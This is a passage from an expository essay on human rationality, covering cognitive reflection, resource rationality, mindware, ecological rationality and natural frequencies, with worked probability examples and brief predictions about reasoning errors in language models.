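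The main rival explanation is that the test largely measures numeracy, or skill with numbers, which is also the objection to Bates's use of it. The 2011 study did not test numeracy separately. Sobkow, Olszewska and Sirota examined this explanation in *The Factor Structure of Cognitive Reflection, Numeracy, and Fluid intelligence*, using a verbal version of the test. One question says that Mary's father has five daughters, gives the names of four as Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and asks for the fifth. People tend to say "Nunu", but the answer is Mary. Like the bat and ball question, it has a tempting wrong answer, but it involves no mathematics.

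The researchers gave both versions to a large and varied sample of Polish adults, along with tests of numeracy and fluid intelligence. They compared several models of how the tests were related. In the best-fitting model, the numerical reflection questions shared a factor with the numeracy questions, even though the numeracy questions contain no traps. The verbal reflection questions formed a factor separate from both numeracy and fluid intelligence.

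This supports the critics' view of Frederick's original test and Stanovich's view of reflection. The bat-and-ball problem and the test's other questions seem to depend heavily on skill with numbers. But some people fall into traps more than others even without numbers, and earlier research found that the verbal test, like the numerical one, predicts belief bias, denominator neglect and impatience. Women score lower than men on the numerical test but not on the verbal one. Sobkow and colleagues cite evidence that anxiety leads some women to miscalculate, which has nothing to do with saving effort.

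A 2022 meta-analysis by Otero, Salgado and Moscoso is less favourable to Stanovich. It found that general intelligence accounts for most of the differences in reflection scores and numerical ability for a small part, and it found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. However, very few of the studies it combined used the verbal test, so its findings mostly apply to the version that critics already regarded as a numeracy test.

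Two results are harder to explain on the view that people save mental effort. If errors on the test came mainly from stopping too soon, people who took longer should be right much more often. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) cites a correlation of only .18 between response time and accuracy, which means response time accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in accuracy. In the article's own experiment, 249 people each made 250 choices that required combining several clues of differing reliability, and 16 choices between risky options. People with high reflection scores made better choices, even though none of the problems had a tempting wrong answer to override.

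The same mathematical model best described the choices of both high and low scorers. In it, the clues reinforce or weaken one another until they form a coherent interpretation, and high scorers appeared to do this more efficiently and consistently. So people can score high on the test for reasons other than switching from fast to slow thinking. Some may be better at both, which would also fit the finding that many people who solve the bat-and-ball problem get it right from the start.

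None of this rules out miserliness. Some people in Meyer's study corrected their answers once they knew which were wrong, so they must have had the ability. But a low score on the original test could mean poor numeracy, low ability, maths anxiety or a habit of not checking, so we should be careful about using it to call anyone a miser.

### When it pays to stop thinking

Stanovich describes miserliness as a source of irrationality. But thinking uses time and energy that people could spend on something else, and someone who deliberated over every choice in a supermarket would never get home. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed this point into a theory called resource rationality. They compare the methods of thinking that a person's limited brain can carry out, and define the rational one as the method *h* with the highest value of:

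expected benefit of *h* − expected cost of *h*

Choosing a method of reasoning involves weighing the quality of the resulting decision against the time, mental effort and other resources the method takes. A method that gives worse answers can be the rational choice if it saves enough of those resources.

Suppose you have to bet on one of two horses that race each other regularly. One wins 70 per cent of the time, but you don't know offhand which. You can recall a past race and who won it. Each memory is a mental sample, with a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the better horse.

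If one horse beats another in 70 per cent of their races, and you recall one race and back the winner, you will choose the better horse 70 per cent of the time. Your bet then wins with a probability of .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58, where the second term is the chance that you choose the worse horse and it wins. If you recall three races and back the horse that won most of them, the probability that you choose the better horse rises to .7³ + 3 × .7² × .3 = .784, and the probability that your bet wins rises to .784 × .7 + .216 × .3, or about .61. If you could recall an unlimited number of races, you would always choose the better horse, but your bet would still win only 70 per cent of the time.

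| Races recalled | Chance of choosing the better horse | Expected payoff, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| None (a guess) | .50 | .50 |
| One | .70 | .58 |
| Three | .78 | .61 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .70 |

If a winning bet pays $10, recalling one race is worth 80 cents more than guessing, while recalling two more adds only 34 cents. Stopping at one race is therefore best if the time and effort of recalling each race cost you the equivalent of 17 to 80 cents, or about 1.7 to 8 per cent of the payout. Above that, guessing is better. (If you skip the third race whenever the first two agree, you recall fewer races on average, which raises the lower limit to about 24 cents.) But if the bet pays $1,000 and recalling a race still costs 20 cents, the two extra races are worth about $34 and cost 40 cents, so it would be foolish to stop at one.

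People who match probabilities in the experiment with the red and green lights also succeed 58 per cent of the time. Someone who recalled one earlier flash before each guess and predicted the same colour would say red 70 per cent of the time. Probability matching could therefore be a method that takes little effort and works reasonably well, rather than a failure to understand probability.

On this view, a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that someone was irrational, because we also need to know how much effort a better answer would have taken and what it was worth to them. A volunteer who gains nothing by solving the bat-and-ball problem may be right not to spend a minute on it. But if we can assume that thinking takes as much effort as we like, we can make any amount of thought look optimal. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the effort separately, or check whether people think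 harder when more is at stake, as in experiments with payment.

Some errors are still hard to defend as a way of saving effort. If Frederick's offer of a larger sum next month were real, working out the return would take perhaps half a minute and could be worth $400. The jelly bean choice is even harder to defend, because many of the people who chose the bigger can had already worked out that it was the worse bet and ignored the result. They might reply that suppressing an impulse also takes effort, but it is hard to believe that avoiding that effort was worth a lower chance of winning.

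The horse example also assumes that each sample is more likely to be right than wrong. On a problem with a tempting wrong answer, each sample is more likely to be wrong, so thinking more in the same way makes things worse. For example, if each attempt at a problem with two possible answers has a .3 chance of being right, the majority of three attempts has only a .216 chance. People have to switch to a different method to solve such a problem, but they see no reason to because they feel confident in the tempting answer.

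Stanovich agrees with the defenders of resource rationality that the great majority of automatic responses are rational, and they accept that a method that takes little effort sometimes gives the wrong answer. They disagree about how well people judge when to stop thinking. Saving effort is a sensible general policy, but people decide how much to think partly by how confident they feel, and they can feel confident when their answer is wrong.

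### Predictions for AI

If AI systems make errors because they save effort, extra reasoning should help most on problems that have a tempting wrong answer but that the model has the skill to solve. A model need not share the human motive of avoiding unpleasant thinking, since any pressure to save tokens could come from its training or from the effort setting a user chooses. If that pressure is why a model saves effort, reducing it should make the model check its answers more often. It is a separate question whether AI systems also have thinking habits distinct from their ability, as the three-level model proposes for people.

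The different miserly failures should look different in a model's written reasoning. A model that defaults to its first answer should write little or nothing before it responds. One that considers only a single version of the situation might write a great deal without ever considering that Anne could be either married or unmarried. Researchers could test for this by changing the names and replacing marriage with another relationship, then checking whether the model works through both cases. In an override failure, the model would reach the right answer in its written reasoning but give the wrong one in its final response.

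Resource rationality predicts that a well-designed system will use more tokens when a mistake would have serious consequences and further reasoning is likely to help. Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times in separate conversations and take the majority answer. This should help if the model is right more often than not. But on a problem where it usually gives the tempting wrong answer, more short attempts will make the majority answer more likely to be wrong, and only longer or different reasoning could correct it.

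## The view that people lack good rules or hold bad ones

Thinking harder only helps people who know rules that apply to the problem. Someone who has never learned how probabilities combine can be patient, careful and open-minded and still misread a medical test. Stanovich calls this missing knowledge a mindware gap. People can also hold bad rules that make their reasoning worse, which he calls contaminated mindware.

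### A problem that effort does not solve

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer to the virus problem, in which one person in 1,000 is ill and 5 per cent of healthy people test positive:

chance of illness after a positive result = share of people who are ill and test positive ÷ share of people who test positive

The first share is .001, because the test detects everyone who is ill. The second also includes the healthy people who test positive, so it is .001 + .999 × .05, or .05095. Dividing the first by the second gives .0196, or about 2 per cent.

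Most people who answer 95 per cent have presumably subtracted the 5 per cent error rate from 100. In the bat-and-ball problem, they could find their mistake by checking, because everyone knows how to add up prices and these come to $1.20 instead of $1.10. But in the virus problem, repeating the subtraction would give 95 again, so they would have no reason to doubt their answer.

They might instead picture 1,000 people and count the positive results, which leads to the right answer. But anyone who thinks of this has found the rule in another form, and finding it is hard. People gambled with dice for thousands of years before mathematicians worked out the basic theory of probability in the seventeenth century.

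Experience may not correct the mistake either, because 95 per cent is sometimes right. With the same test, the answer depends on how common the illness is:

| People tested who are ill | Chance that a positive result means illness |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

A doctor who tests only patients with clear symptoms may be seeing cases near the bottom of the table, where ignoring the base rate does little harm. The same habit leads to serious errors when a hospital starts screening healthy people. In Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, Stanovich reports that both medical staff and laypeople make this error.

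People may also lack the rule that a treated group should be compared with a control group. In Scientific American, he describes a trial in which 200 of 275 treated patients improved, as did 50 of 65 untreated ones. Most people conclude that the treatment works because 73 per cent of the treated patients improved, although 77 per cent of the untreated patients did too. Someone who has never learned to look at a control group has no reason to work out the second figure.

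A missing rule can do serious damage. *A Taxonomy of Bias* mentions a paediatrician who testified that the odds against two cot deaths in one family were 73 million to one. The figure came from squaring the odds against a single death, roughly 8,500 to one. This is correct only if the two deaths are unrelated, and children in the same family share genes and a home. Low intelligence and lack of effort probably don't explain the mistake, since this was a senior doctor testifying in a murder trial.

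### Uneven teaching

Intelligence tests deliberately leave out most rules of this kind. Bensley (2023) explains in *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* that test designers sample general knowledge broadly so that the tests are fair to people with different backgrounds. A person can therefore score very well without having heard of Bayes' theorem.

Stanovich argues that people often learn such rules late or are never taught them at school. In Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, he treats probability, logic and scientific inference as cultural inventions. A student who had taken one introductory statistics course and travelled back a couple of centuries could get rich at the gaming tables, because hardly any of the other gamblers, though no less intelligent, would know the rules of probability.

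He offers no survey of what schools teach, so his claim that teaching is uneven rests mostly on his own observation. But that claim implies that teaching should improve people's reasoning without changing their general ability. Bensley describes a study in which two classes of psychology students practised analysing arguments and scientific evidence. One class concentrated on popular misconceptions about psychology and the other on errors of reasoning. Both classes got better at recognising misconceptions and errors, and the class that concentrated on misconceptions improved more, even though the two had started with similar grades and SAT scores. This is encouraging, but both classes were taught, so we can't tell how much they would have improved just by taking the tests twice.

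Some useful mindware is simple. Stanovich told readers of Big Questions Online that people who practise saying "think of the opposite" to themselves become less prone to anchoring, overconfidence and several other biases. He expects probability to be harder to teach because much of it is counterintuitive. However, this habit closely resembles a thinking disposition, which his three-level model places at the reflective level. *A Taxonomy of Bias* calls such habits "strategic mindware", which makes it hard to distinguish a missing rule from a missing inclination.

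A mindware gap is a good explanation of why a particular clever person gets the virus problem wrong, but it is also a weaker explanation of why intelligent people in general are often irrational. If people learn rules through education, and intelligent people learn more from it, then knowledge of the rules should rise with intelligence, and it does. In 2009, Stanovich put the correlation between intelligence and adequate mindware at .25 to .35. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he gives a range of .45 to .55 for probabilistic and scientific reasoning, but only .25 to .35 for avoiding framing and anchoring. So intelligence predicts the skills that depend heavily on taught rules better than it predicts some of the others.

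### How knowledge, detection and override depend on one another

Lacking a rule and failing to use it differ by degree. Stanovich explains how in a 2016 book chapter, published in Russian translation as *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (2020), and develops the argument in a 2018 article, *Miserliness in Human Cognition*.

To avoid a tempting wrong answer, a person has to know a rule that leads to a better one, notice that the tempting answer conflicts with the rule, and then override that answer. Stanovich calls the second step detection. Someone who knows nothing about base rates can't detect that "95 per cent" conflicts with them, so they won't override it, however good they are at override. Someone who knows the rule but doesn't notice that it applies won't override the answer either.

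People also learn rules by degrees. The 2018 article divides the process into five stages:

| How well the person knows the rule | Whether they notice the conflict | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | They cannot | Wrong, because of a mindware gap |
| Slightly | They could, but don't | Wrong, because they see no need for override |
| Moderately | Probably | Wrong, because override fails |
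| Well | Very probably | Right, after override |
| Automatically | Very easily | Right immediately, without override |

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould seems to have been at a middle stage with the Linda problem. He knew that Linda was less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but he kept feeling that she couldn't just be a bank teller. At the last stage, the rule has become a Type 1 process. An experienced statistician may read "1 in 1,000" and immediately see that most positive results will be false.

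This would help explain why many people who solve the bat-and-ball problem get it right from the start. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, accept that older theories, presumably including Stanovich's own, exaggerated how often override matters.

It also makes cognitive misers harder to identify. The less well someone has learned a rule, the more effort it takes to use it against a tempting answer, so a person who seems not to have made the effort may not have learned the rule well enough. Stanovich suggests that how well a person knows a rule and how easily they detect a conflict between it and a tempting answer may be the same thing.

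*Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) tested the 2018 model on 196 people. To find out how automatic their rules were, Burič gave them problems without a tempting wrong answer and made them respond within five or seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. They then answered again without the time limit or the dots. They were also given problems that did have a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a rich person picked from a group of 995 dustmen and 5 lawyers is more likely to be a dustman or a lawyer.

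People who knew the rules did somewhat better on the tempting problems. Unrestricted answers on the neutral problems correlated with accuracy on the tempting ones at .34 for base rates and .20 for judging arguments. But having an automatic rule was almost unrelated to detecting a conflict, which Burič measured by how much people slowed down or lost confidence when a problem contained one. Burič concludes that the study gives very little support to the model.

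The study probably couldn't have settled the matter. It measured detection only on tempting problems that people got wrong, so anyone who had mastered a rule contributed little data. Burič also points out that a person who applies a rule fully automatically may never feel a conflict. That would contradict Stanovich's claim that detection is easiest at the last stage, but not his claim that people need to know a rule before they can notice they have broken it.

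### Contaminated mindware

Stanovich defines contaminated mindware as learned material that leads people to act against their own interests and that resists critical evaluation. *A Taxonomy of Bias* gives the example of Albania, where half the adults fell victim to Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. The early investors did get paid, so they could recommend the schemes in good faith.

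In another example, some psychotherapists in the 1980s believed that they could recover repressed memories of childhood abuse. Patients who had remembered nothing before therapy began to describe satanic rituals, and the therapists took these descriptions as proof without looking for independent evidence. Courts convicted several people. The therapists lacked some mindware, since scientific training would have taught them to look for other explanations, but they also held a theory by which anything a patient came to remember counted as confirmation. They were educated, and the theory spread through their professional associations.

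Stanovich uses meme theory to explain why people take up ideas that harm them. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a belief, that people copy from one another. Genes that are good at getting copied become common whether or not they benefit the animal that carries them, and Dawkins proposed that the same is true of memes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the memes a person takes in largely shape their mind. The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further in *The Meme Machine* (1999) and described the self as an illusion that memes produce. Stanovich can't easily accept her view, because he wants people to examine their memes and reject the bad ones, which requires a self that can reject them.

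Many beliefs spread for reasons we can explain without meme theory. They may be useful, suit inherited dispositions, or encourage believers to have many children and raise them in the faith. Stanovich adds that some beliefs spread because of what they contain. For example, people may pass on a useless chain letter because it falsely threatens misfortune to anyone who doesn't send it to five others.

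The content of a belief can also stop people from checking it. Some beliefs are impossible to disprove, and some are taught along with the idea that blind faith is a virtue. Others make testing them seem too dangerous. For example, some groups that practise female genital mutilation believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, so few parents would risk testing the belief.

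### Whether "contaminated" means more than "false"

In principle, a contaminated belief can be distinguished from an ordinary mistake. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will change their mind after a glance at an atlas. A contaminated belief should survive a correction that clear, and we should be able to identify what in it helps it survive. By this standard, even a true belief could spread in an unhealthy way if people held it because they were afraid to question it.

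Psychologists have mostly measured what people believe rather than how they respond to correction. The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking covers contaminated mindware with subtests on superstition, anti-science attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and harmful beliefs about oneself. Its designers assumed for scoring that the ideal amount of contaminated mindware was zero. Stanovich now thinks this approach to conspiracy beliefs has "numerous defects", because conspiracies do happen and a rational person should suspect some of them. He and Toplak prefer to study a general disposition to believe in forces hidden from the public, which removes conspiracy beliefs, one of the main examples of contaminated mindware, from the category.

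The meme explanation can also be circular. If the only evidence that a belief is good at spreading is that it has spread, calling it good at spreading explains nothing. To avoid this, researchers have to say in advance which feature makes the belief spread and then test it, for instance by circulating a chain letter with and without the threat and counting the copies. Even then, they would have to rule out simpler explanations. Stanovich tells Visser that astrology is a large industry with newspaper columns, books and radio shows, and people who make money from an idea will promote it whatever it contains. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects more fundamentally that people rarely copy ideas. They reconstruct them from what they hear and what they already know, so ideas may change too much as they spread to behave like genes.

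Stanovich recommends using the idea of memes to examine one's own beliefs, especially those learned in childhood. This is reasonable advice, but the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, since most people also learned true things as children, such as that the earth is round.

The most useful part of the idea does not depend on memes. Some beliefs do discourage people from testing them, and a course in probability will not help someone who never applies it to the belief in question. Stanovich is pessimistic about teaching for a similar reason. He thinks people who hold such beliefs have too much mindware, unlike people with a mindware gap, who have too little.

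### Clever believers

Stanovich suggests that contaminated mindware may appeal to intelligent people as much as to others, or even more, because it is often complicated. *A Taxonomy of Bias* supports this with a survey of a Mensa club in Canada. Of the members surveyed, all admitted to Mensa for scoring in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test, 44 per cent believed in astrology, 51 per cent in biorhythms and 56 per cent in visitors from outer space.

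This is weak evidence. Most people with high IQs never join Mensa, and those who do may be unusual in other ways, as one reader of *A Taxonomy of Bias* pointed out. The figures also lack a comparison group. Surveys that Stanovich cites elsewhere put belief in astrology at 25 per cent of the population, but different wording could account for some of the gap between that and the Mensa figure. Some of the Mensa members may also have misunderstood "biorhythms", the theory that fixed cycles starting at birth govern a person's mood and abilities. Another reader thought the word might just refer to the need for regular sleep.

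Individual cases are easy to find. Arthur Conan Doyle, the doctor who created Sherlock Holmes, believed in fairies and thought he was speaking to his dead son through a medium. Yet he was properly sceptical of Robert Koch's ideas about tuberculosis. Bensley attributes the difference to motive, so the case doesn't show that spiritualism especially appealed to clever people.

Larger studies suggest that ability gives people some protection. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (Imhoff and Bertlich, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people with higher cognitive ability were less likely to believe in conspiracies. In one study that Bensley reviews, ability was the strongest predictor of rejecting both conspiracy and paranormal claims. In another, a test of scientific reasoning predicted who rejected unfounded claims even after the researchers controlled for ability, as we would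 expect if mindware has its own effect.

The evidence on paranormal belief is less consistent. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function* (Dean, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 71 studies with 20,993 participants and found very mixed results. Believers tended to think more intuitively, to favour evidence that confirmed their views, and to be worse at judging randomness and at reasoning about "if" statements. But the average study reported 43 significance tests, about two of which would come out positive by chance, and only 12 studies corrected for this. Nearly two-thirds used undergraduates, who vary less in ability than the general population.

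A modest negative correlation between intelligence and unfounded belief would still leave many intelligent people with unfounded beliefs. If the correlation were −.2, about a third of people with an IQ of 130 would hold more such beliefs than the average person.

Results for analytic thinking also conflict. *Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories* cites a meta-analysis that links an analytic style to weaker conspiracy beliefs. But *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* grouped people by how strongly they believed in conspiracies and found no difference between the groups in cognitive reflection scores. It mentions one possible reason, an earlier finding that reflection went with less conspiracy belief only among people who valued basing their beliefs on evidence. People who can reflect may not do so about a belief they are happy with.

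Two experiments from Imhoff's laboratory suggest that the type of conspiracy theory also matters. In the first, participants read invented conspiracy theories that other people had rated for plausibility. Participants with low reflection scores were more likely to believe the implausible theories, but reflection was unrelated to belief in the plausible ones. In the second, the researchers used the same theory throughout and varied whether the evidence supported it. Again, measures of thinking predicted belief only when the theory lacked support.

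Imhoff and Bertlich conclude that earlier research may have shown little more than that less sophisticated thinkers agree more readily with false statements. This counts against treating conspiracy beliefs as a special kind of contamination. But good thinkers were not more willing to believe the theories that the evidence supported, as they should have been if they simply followed the evidence.

### What the view predicts for AI

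A large language model's training text contains nearly all the rules that psychologists say people lack, so missing mindware should seldom cause its errors, at least where the rule is well known. If a model can state Bayes' theorem but still answers 95 per cent to a new version of the virus problem, the error has another cause. A researcher can test whether a rule is missing by putting it in the prompt. This should correct the answer if the model lacked the rule, whereas a higher effort setting should help mainly if the model had the rule but wasn't using it.

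Stanovich's five stages suggest, more specifically, that a model will apply a rule even when it writes few reasoning tokens if the rule appears often, and in many forms, in its training text. Rarer rules should need more tokens and be the first to fail when the wording disguises the problem. A fair test would need an unfamiliar version of the virus problem, such as one about a factory scanner that rejects 5 per cent of good parts.

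The text also contains nearly every popular false belief, and a model will learn these along with many of the refutations. But the features that protect a belief in people should have less effect on a model. A chain letter, for example, threatens misfortune to anyone who breaks the chain, and that threat doesn't apply to a model. We therefore expect models to pick up contaminated beliefs but to drop them as readily as other errors when given good evidence. If a model is instead harder to correct on the beliefs that people find hard to give up than on ordinary mistakes that are just as common in its training text, then it has picked up the resistance along with the belief.

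## The view that minds are used outside the conditions they fit

A method of judgment can work well in one setting and badly in another, so people can make errors without being lazy or ignorant. Two theories explain errors this way, and people often confuse them. According to the theory of evolutionary mismatch, natural selection gave people mental habits that helped their ancestors, but some of these habits cause errors in modern life. According to the theory of ecological rationality, how well a simple method works depends on how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it, whether they inherited the method or learned it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known defender of ecological rationality, argues that simple methods work well where they fit, and that many supposed biases come from the way psychologists test for them.

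Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, give an example that suits both theories. A dot shaded at the top looks like a hollow, but if you turn the page upside down, it looks like a bump. People's visual systems interpret shading as if light came from a single source above. This was true when the light came from the sun or moon, and it is still a good guide to most solid objects, but on a flat page it produces an illusion. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer call this a "good" error because it comes from a reasonable assumption, and they think every intelligent system makes such errors.

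### Genes and persons

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich argues that some mental habits serve people's genes at the expense of the people themselves. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes spread, which is usually good for the person too. Someone who can avoid walking into trees is more likely to have children and to enjoy life. But a taste for sugar and fat, which helped people survive food shortages, now harms many who live near a supermarket. People who use contraception put their own goals first. They enjoy sex, a pleasure that evolved because it led to children, without having children.

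Stanovich and West suggest that Type 1 processes mostly follow what helped genes spread, while Type 2 processing is better at serving a person's own goals. Probability matching may be a case where the two conflict. If every animal looked for food in the place that has it 70 per cent of the time, that place would be crowded, and an animal that sometimes went elsewhere might eat more. But someone guessing the colour of a light has no competitors, so matching only makes their guesses less accurate.

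This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe how our ancestors thought. Matching could equally be a shortcut that people learn to save effort. To support an evolutionary explanation, researchers need a prediction that does not also follow from the alternatives.

### Catching cheats

The psychologist Leda Cosmides looked for such a prediction in the four-card task. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people correctly turn over the beer and the 16. In Stanovich and West's research, 143 of 215 students solved this version, but only 17 of 214 solved a version with an ordinary rule about travel destinations.

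Cosmides thinks this happens because people who traded favours needed to notice anyone who took a benefit without meeting its conditions, and so evolved a specialised ability to detect cheats. This ability should work even for unfamiliar rules, so she invented a tribe in which a man must have a tattoo to eat cassava root. Most people still found the right cards. When she reversed the rule, so that logic called for different cards, they still tended to choose the ones that would expose a cheat, which is hard to explain by familiarity or better logic.

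Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed instead that people learn general rules about permission from everyday life. Their explanation covers cases where nobody is obviously cheating. For example, 127 of 214 students solved a version in which a shop's manager had to approve any sale over $30. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the realistic versions are a different task from the original. People doing the original task have to find out whether a rule is true, while people doing the drinking task take the rule for granted and look for someone who breaks it, which may be easier for reasons unrelated to evolution.

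The experiments show that what a rule is about strongly affects how people reason with it. They are much weaker evidence that humans evolved a mechanism for detecting cheats, because every adult has had years of practice with permissions, promises and people who break rules.

### Why ignoring information can help

Ecological rationality has a firmer basis, which comes from statistics. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, divide the average squared error of a method's predictions into three parts:

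total error = bias² + variance + noise

Across many samples of data, a method's bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictable part of the world, which no method can remove.

Suppose a town's average temperature in July is 20°C, and single days vary around it with a standard deviation of 4°C. One visitor estimates the average by taking the mean of the temperatures on two July days picked at random. This estimate is unbiased, with a variance of 4² ÷ 2 = 8. A second visitor ignores both readings and guesses the national average, 18°C. That guess is always 2 degrees too low, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is zero. The second visitor's expected squared error is therefore half the first's. With four readings the two methods would tie, and with more than four,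 averaging the readings would be better.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days, and the more flexible the curve, the closer it came to those days. But a fairly simple curve was best at predicting the other days, because the more flexible ones also followed random variation in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

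Gigerenzer's best-known example of a simple method is take-the-best, a rule for comparing two things. To judge which of two German cities is larger, you begin with the clue that is most often right, such as whether a city is the capital. If only one of them is, you choose it and stop. If neither is, you try the next best clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. You never combine clues, so later ones can't change the choice.

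Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every clue a weight and adds them all up. It chooses the weights that best fit the cases it already has. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report a contest on 20 sets of data, where each method had to say which of two cities, schools or other things scored higher on some measure:

| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the data it was fitted to | Correct on new data |
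|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting all clues equally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Trying clues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the data used to fit it but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost only four. Take-the-best ignores how clues overlap, so it has less to estimate from a small sample and its variance is lower. When researchers changed it to account for the overlap in a comparison of German cities, it did no better than more complex methods.

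However, the contest favoured simple methods. Jason Collins, in a review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, notes that regression was given only the direction of each clue. When it could use the full numbers, it tied with take-the-best at 76 per cent on new data. Bayesian networks, a more complex statistical method, beat take-the-best by three points. Most of the data sets were also small. In one, regression had to weigh 18 variables using half of a sample of 57 schools. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, calls a regression on so little data "rubbish". The contest shows that a simple rule can win when data are scarce, as they often are in life, but not that simple rules are generally better. Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe an artificial environment in which take-the-best has no bias and still loses to a more complex version of itself.

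Whether people use simple rules only where they fit is a separate question. One such rule is to assume that a city you have heard of is larger than one you haven't. This usually works because large cities are in the news more. Todd and Gigerenzer report that over 90 per cent of people in their experiments chose in line with this rule, even after learning facts about the cities that should have made them abandon it. Although these results are good evidence that people use the rule, they give little reason to think people know when to stop using it.

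### Natural frequencies

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) makes Gigerenzer's most influential argument about testing, that we can't tell whether people can reason in line with Bayes' theorem unless we specify how they receive the information. A calculator designed for Arabic numerals fails when given Roman ones, even though it can do arithmetic.

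They proposed presenting probabilities as natural frequencies, counts like those a person might collect from experience. Suppose 1 per cent of women screened for breast cancer have it, and a mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of those with cancer and about 9.6 per cent of those without. Few people can work out from these figures how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* restates these figures as counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. The counts make it easier to see that only 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results, or about 7.8 per cent, have cancer.

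Natural frequencies help, but most people still fail. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports a meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, which found that they raised the share of correct answers from 4 to 24 per cent. Doctors do better, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians gave the right answer 46 per cent of the time with frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21 per cent could interpret a positive mammogram from probabilities. After they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87 per cent could. But that result supports the mindware view at least as much as this one, because the gynaecologists had learned a new technique.

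Cosmides and her colleague John Tooby proposed that people evolved mechanisms for reasoning about probability that work on counts of events and can't use percentages, which are a recent invention. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes the main alternative explanation, the nested-sets account, which holds that counts help because they make it clear which groups contain which others. A diagram or a clearer description could do the same, and people would need no special mechanism for frequencies.

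Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, compared the two explanations using differences between people. If an evolved mechanism processes frequencies automatically, general differences in how people think should matter little, but these differences did predict who solved the problems. This favours the nested-sets explanation, though it is evidence only against the claim that the processing is automatic.

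Natural frequencies also leave less to calculate. The counts already include the base rate, so people usually need only one addition to find the total number of positive results. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites evidence that success drops sharply when a problem requires more than one operation, even if each is simple. The shorter calculation would help anyone with a limited working memory, whether or not their ancestors were used to natural frequencies.

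Weber and colleagues found another reason so many people fail. Many participants turned the counts back into percentages and then went wrong in the harder calculation. The researchers blame German schools, which mostly teach probability through percentages and fractions. This habit also doesn't fit the problem, but it comes from the classroom rather than from evolution.

### What abler people answer

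Critics also argue that people often answer a different question from the one the psychologist meant to ask. In the Linda problem, "Linda is a bank teller" appears near "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", so a reader might take the shorter statement to mean that she isn't a feminist, in which case it isn't a mistake to call the longer one more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, tested this by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement. The error rate fell from 85 to 57 per cent, so misreading explains some of the errors but probably not most of them.

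Stanovich and West reply with evidence about who gives which answer. They build on Tversky and Paul Slovic's idea that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they accept it. More able people should therefore favor the textbook answer if it is right, or the critics' reading if that is the more intelligent one. Of 150 students who saw both statements about Linda, the 121 who committed the conjunction fallacy scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who avoided it. On the four-card task about destinations, those who chose the textbook cards scored 83 points higher than the rest.

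This is a reasonable way to choose between two readings of an ambiguous question, but it has limits. Even among students in the top quarter for ability, 56 per cent committed the fallacy and 82 per cent failed the four-card task. The SAT also rewards people for working out what an examiner wants, which may partly explain the difference between the groups.

The argument gives a strange result on the rare-disease problem. Students who answered above 90 per cent had higher ability than those who answered below 10 per cent, although the correct answer is about 2 per cent. Stanovich and West took this as a reason to doubt whether the textbook norm applies to such problems. But the person in the problem is picked at random, so an answer above 90 per cent can't be right. The abler students more likely understood only part of the problem, as some people in Burgoyne's study may have done. The pattern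 also partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed the confusing phrase "false positive rate". Abler people's answers can help us interpret a question, but they aren't a reason to reject the arithmetic.

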